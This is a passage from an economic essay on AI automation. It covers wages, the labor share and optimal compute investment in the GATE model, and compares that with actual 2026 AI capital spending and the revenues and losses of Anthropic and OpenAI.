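Earlier figures give a rough idea of the limit. A computer that matches the brain at 1e15 FLOP per second performs 3.6e18 FLOP in an hour, which would cost $3.60 at the price per FLOP of Grok 4's training run. The frontier agents of 2026 appear to cost about $50 an hour. Cheaper chips would lower the limit, but strong demand for compute elsewhere would raise it.

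Average wages don't necessarily fall. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, Restrepo writes that average wages are higher than before if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Together, workers could still produce what they produced before, and compute adds to that. The argument is weaker if AI companies compete with workers for other scarce resources, such as land or energy.

Some models give a much worse result for workers. Tom Cunningham's compendium *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes a 2024 simulation by Korinek and Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year while wages fall by about 85 percent.

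Restrepo finds that labor's share of total income approaches zero even if average wages rise, because compute keeps growing and the human workforce doesn't. Suppose each of the world's 3.6 billion workers is worth 1e15 FLOP per second, and compute is the only other source of income. Once the world had ten times as much compute as all its workers are worth, labor would receive one-eleventh of total income. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 2e22 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, less than 1 percent of what the workers are worth.

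## The economic case for investing more in compute

People worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year from work. If AI will eventually do most of that work, having it do so a year sooner could be worth trillions of dollars, and even a modest chance of speeding it up might justify spending far more on compute than companies do now. Epoch AI made this argument in its 2024 study of the limits on training runs. It estimated global labor income at $60 trillion and argued that investing trillions would make sense even to capture a fraction of that income.

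### Optimal investment in GATE

The imaginary planner in *GATE* decides how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, or 24 percent of world output. The investment covers chips, data centers, chip factories and research.

Actual spending was far lower. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the 2025 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the infrastructure for AI. The total was $381 billion, about one sixty-fifth of the planner's figure, even with warehouses and offices included.

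Potlogea and Ho then added two of the frictions from their growth simulations. Investment in 2025 barely changed when they assumed that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. When they also assumed that investors saw only a 50 percent chance of full automation, investment fell to about 15 percent of world output, or roughly $16 trillion.

When Epoch AI released *GATE* in March 2025, it gave a spending figure of nearly $20 trillion a year and called it unrealistic, because AI in the model can do physical work without robots. Nobody at Epoch AI proposed spending $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason the model differs from reality, but they still took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little, to be weighed against the harm AI might do.

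### What a year is worth

Epoch AI's 2024 study also calculated how much consumption people should be willing to give up to bring automation forward. It assumed that consumption stays constant until automation arrives and is unlimited afterward, and that extra consumption matters less the richer people are. The share worth giving up every year until automation arrives is then

1 − (1 − β^(T₁+1))/(1 − β^(T₂+1))

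where T₂ is the number of years until automation without the extra investment, T₁ is the number with it, and β is the weight people give to next year relative to this one. With β at 0.98, moving automation from 30 years away to 20 is worth 26 percent of consumption. For the United States, Epoch AI put that at about $4.7 trillion a year.

The result doesn't depend very much on the assumption of unlimited consumption. If automation only doubled consumption, getting it the same ten years sooner would still be worth about 15 percent. Getting it one year sooner, in 29 years instead of 30, is worth 2.3 percent under the original assumptions, or about $440 billion annually for the United States.

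The next example uses invented numbers to compare society with an investor. Suppose extra spending could bring automation forward from 11 years away to 10, and that AI's work would then add $50 trillion a year to world output. (In *GATE*'s production function, doubling total labor input while holding physical capital fixed adds about $59 trillion.) The extra spending would buy one additional year of that output, 10 years from now.

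| Illustration: one year's acceleration | Value |
|---|---|
| Extra output, ten years from now | $50 trillion |
| Value to society today, discounted at 5 percent a year | $31 trillion |
| With a 10 percent chance of success | $3.1 trillion |
| To an investor who captures a fifth of the gain | $610 billion |
| To the same investor, discounted at 15 percent a year | $250 billion |

The 10 percent chance reduces the value for both society and the investor. The year is worth about 12 times as much to society because the investor captures only a fifth of the gain and probably requires a higher return. The 15 percent rate is the return Wachter and Wachter assume investors require on AI capital. If AI could do only remote work, for which Erdil estimated worldwide pay of $20 trillion, all the values would be 60 percent lower.

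The example assumes that AI's work adds to what people already produce. If AI instead replaced workers who then produced nothing, output would stay the same and the workers' pay would go to the owners of AI. Investors could profit greatly, but society would gain only the workers' free time. Total pay therefore measures the potential size of the market for AI, but it measures the social gain only if the displaced workers find something else useful to do or AI does additional work.

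### How much time money can buy

The case for spending more also depends on how much it costs to gain a year. At the growth rates used earlier for the largest training run, 3.8-fold a year in physical compute and 3-fold in algorithms, effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year. At that rate, doubling all spending would bring any given level of effective compute forward by only three and a half months. Raising spending 33-fold, from the $755 billion that the five companies forecast for 2026 to $25 trillion, would bring it forward by about 17 months.

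In the example, 17 months would be worth about $44 trillion to society if success were certain. But spending would have to stay 33 times as high until automation arrived, because most of the compute available at any time is recent. Ten years of spending at that level would cost far more than $44 trillion.

This arithmetic leaves out much of the benefit, because more chips would also speed up research on algorithms and run more digital workers. Enormous spending is worthwhile in the *GATE* model partly because the payoff comes within a few years. If automation is a decade away no matter how much anyone spends, the case for a huge increase today is much weaker.

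Extra spending saves more time when progress is slow. If spending stopped growing in 2030 and algorithms improved only 1.4-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 2.1-fold a year, and doubling it would save 11 months.

### Why companies spend so much less

An AI company rarely keeps the full value of its product. When several companies offer similar models, each must cut prices to keep its customers, and a given level of performance has become about 13 times cheaper every year. Customers receive most of the gain. Potlogea and Ho's test understates this effect because it lowers only the return on research, while the planner still counts the whole benefit of the chips.

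Competition can also push spending up. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company invests as though it might win, so together they invest more than the market can repay. Wachter and Wachter think the present buildout is such a race. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin debated which effect is stronger in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Fradkin guessed that companies' inability to capture the gains outweighs the race. Benzell stressed that leading laboratories waste compute by training similar models separately, and suggested dividing *GATE*'s training compute by five. He acknowledged that this might delay automation by only a year.

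Chips also lose value quickly. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts four years and loses 25 percent of its value annually, compared with 7 percent for other capital. With a 15 percent required return, each dollar of AI capital must earn 40 cents a year to be worth buying. A dollar of other capital must earn about 12 cents.

Much of this loss comes from better chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but performs about 200 times as well. Performance per dollar has recently improved 1.49-fold a year. At that rate, a dollar buys nearly five times as much computing power after four years. An investor who expects large profits only in the 2030s therefore has a good reason to wait, unless those profits depend on buying chips now.

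Supply also can't expand at once to meet such spending, because memory, chip packaging and power all limit how fast companies can build. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), reports that Samsung and SK Hynix make roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If AI companies suddenly doubled their orders, much of the money would go into higher prices for the same chips. The price increase would be a cost to the buyers, but for society it would mostly be a transfer to chip and memory makers.

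Transmission lines take longer to build than data centers, so an owner may pay interest for years on a building that earns nothing because it has no power. *The Cost of Abundance*, a pseudonymous essay (Hunchfox, 2026), calculates that a project loses money if its power arrives more than three or four years late.

AI may also turn out to be less capable than investors expect. In Potlogea and Ho's test, that doubt cut investment by more than a third, and an investor who gave full automation only a 10 percent chance would invest even less. Potlogea and Ho add that investors may fear future regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, and that nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work. They also mention psychological factors, such as a reluctance to believe that anything so unusual will happen.

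The gap could also mean that the model is wrong in ways that investors can see. Benzell and Fradkin found that *GATE*'s public version hardly allows for a future without rapid growth. Even when Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings, world output was growing 10 percent a year by about 2030. Fradkin changed one parameter, the fraction that sets the effective compute gap, from 55 to 40 percent, which delayed the surge in growth by a year. He was suspicious of results that changed so much with a parameter whose value nobody knows.

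### The planner who knows everything

Under *GATE*'s default settings, a planner knows in advance how much compute each task will take to automate. The planner also controls all the world's investment and counts every benefit to every person. Economists often use such a planner because competitive markets would make the same choices under ideal conditions. Those conditions include markets for every good and no side effects on outsiders, but AI research does have such side effects.

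*GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out competition between laboratories and the strategic timing of releases. The model also has no prices, wages or interest rates. This makes the investment result hard to test, because diverting a quarter of world output to AI should change interest rates dramatically, and investors could compare the predicted rates with real ones.

Benzell objected to the planner because real savers disagree with one another and are at different stages of life. People who expect AI to make them rich may save less now, which would leave less money to invest in AI. *GATE* allows for some of this, but he thought it probably understated the effect.

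Greenblatt criticized the model from the opposite direction, arguing that it effectively leaves out AI that works much faster or better than people and could, for example, find quicker ways to build chip factories. If he is right, the return on early investment could be higher than in *GATE*. His criticism concerns what AI could achieve, while Benzell's concerns how people would pay for it, so the two don't cancel out.

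The most serious omission may be the harm AI could cause. In the review Epoch AI published, Golub lists loss of control of weapons and biological hazards, and political instability. The companies that decide how much to invest bear only part of this harm and receive only part of the benefits. Golub therefore doubts that the world clearly spends too little on AI research, and notes that slowing that research might be good for society.

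Even a small increase in risk could cancel the gain from getting AI earlier. In the example, world output is about $104 trillion a year, and at a 5 percent discount rate, that output continuing forever is worth about $2,100 trillion today. If AI arriving a year early raised the chance of permanently losing that output by 2.4 percentage points, the expected loss would equal the $50 trillion gain. This counts human life only as lost output, so the tolerable increase in risk is smaller. But earlier AI might also prevent harm, for example by speeding up the search for new medicines, and the calculation leaves out that benefit.

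### Spending and revenue to December 2026

Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent earlier. This figure includes spending on data center construction, networking, and computer purchases above their 2015 to 2022 trend. Some of those extra computers may have gone to ordinary offices.

Wachter and Wachter give a higher figure for the whole year, 2.4 percent of GDP, because they count everything the five companies spend worldwide. The companies forecast $755 billion of capital spending for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of US GDP in the late 1990s. The AI buildout is very large by historical standards, though $755 billion is only about 0.7 percent of world output.

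Most companies still use AI lightly, and the wider economy has shown little return so far. Soto and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others, but it had already been growing faster there. They note that productivity gains from earlier technologies of this kind came years after the investment, so the delay doesn't show that AI has failed.

Anthropic is growing rapidly but has large obligations. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier. It had a net loss of $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to its financing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a third-quarter operating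 loss of $567 million, after a profit in the previous quarter. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months. That total excludes another $150 to $175 billion in expected payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, a year's sales would fall just short of the $70 billion. If revenue kept growing at the latest quarter's rate of 47 percent, the next four quarters would bring in about $195 billion.

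OpenAI's position was worse. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. It lost $13.5 billion from operations in the previous quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Sources blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2, and customers who had not increased their spending. OpenAI responded that its advertising business was growing quickly.

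Share prices fell in the same months. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on November 5, according to The Next Web. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. According to Reuters, investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible political limits on data centers. They still invested in Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November and whose shares were about 45 percent above the offer price on December 4, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

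### How much revenue the spending needs

Wachter and Wachter use AI spending to infer what managers must believe about productivity. For the investments of 2024 through 2027 to earn the required return, productivity in the AI sector must have risen about 2.7-fold, bringing the sector's output to roughly $2.34 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Competition for market share would not justify the spending without a rise in productivity. Even if each company planned as though it would be the only survivor, the implied increase would range from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. These estimates show only what managers would have to believe for the spending to make sense, and the managers could be wrong.

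Their assumptions also give a rough revenue target. The table starts with $620 billion of capital at the end of 2023, subtracts 25 percent a year for depreciation and adds each year's spending. Each dollar of capital must earn 40 cents the following year.

| Year | Capital spending | Capital at year-end | Income needed the next year | Part due to growth in capital since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
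| 2024 | $226 billion | $690 billion | $280 billion | $30 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion | $900 billion | $360 billion | $110 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | $1,430 billion | $570 billion | $320 billion |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | $2,160 billion | $860 billion | $620 billion |

At their latest rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together bring in about $118 billion a year in revenue. To supply all the income in the last column, they would need 2.7 times that much in 2027 and 5.2 times in 2028. Their revenue would have to roughly triple every year from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2028. Anthropic's latest quarterly growth, if it continued, would be more than fast enough, but the growth in OpenAI's autumn results is far too slow.

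Some of this revenue can come from businesses other than Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Meta use many of their chips to improve search and advertising, and cloud companies rent chips to thousands of other customers. However, Anthropic and OpenAI can't pass all of their revenue on to the owners of the chips, because they must also pay for staff, electricity and other costs. Threefold annual growth is therefore a rough guide to what investors need. If revenue grew at ordinary business rates for a few years instead, much of the spending would be unprofitable.

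### Whether a crash would refute the argument

Potlogea and Ho suggest that current spending is too cautious to be a bubble. Wachter and Wachter think it could be one, and compare it to the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more capacity than customers would pay for. Both could be right, because companies can lose money on their investments even if society as a whole would benefit from more investment.

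Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, earns its owner $7 billion over its life and saves customers another $8 billion. Its owner loses $3 billion, but society gains $5 billion. Competition can easily cause this by forcing prices down. Hunchfox expects something similar across the industry, with about $3.8 trillion of AI capital spending from 2023 through 2030, most of it probably unprofitable, but still favors building quickly and letting investors take the losses. The $3.8 trillion total implies that spending would fall sharply after 2027, because the five companies alone would already have spent about $2.6 trillion by then, though not all of it on AI.

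The losses may spread beyond investors. Hunchfox also predicts a credit crunch, and lenders who lose money on data centers may stop lending to other businesses. Wachter and Wachter expect that a collapse in AI investment would lower economic growth. The comparison with fiber also understates the risk, because fiber laid in 1999 could carry traffic for decades, whereas most of today's chips will be obsolete within about four years. Buildings and power connections last longer, but customers must get most of their benefit before the chips become obsolete.

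A loss would count against the social case if it happened because AI wasn't useful. Customers would then not want much more AI even at low prices, and the labor, electricity and materials that went into the data centers would be wasted. Large profits would not prove the social case, because they could come from lower wages, market power or risks that other people bear.

Revenue is price times use, so OpenAI's flat revenue could mean either that customers were buying no more AI than before or that they were getting much more for the same money. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how much work customers were giving its models and what that work was worth to them.
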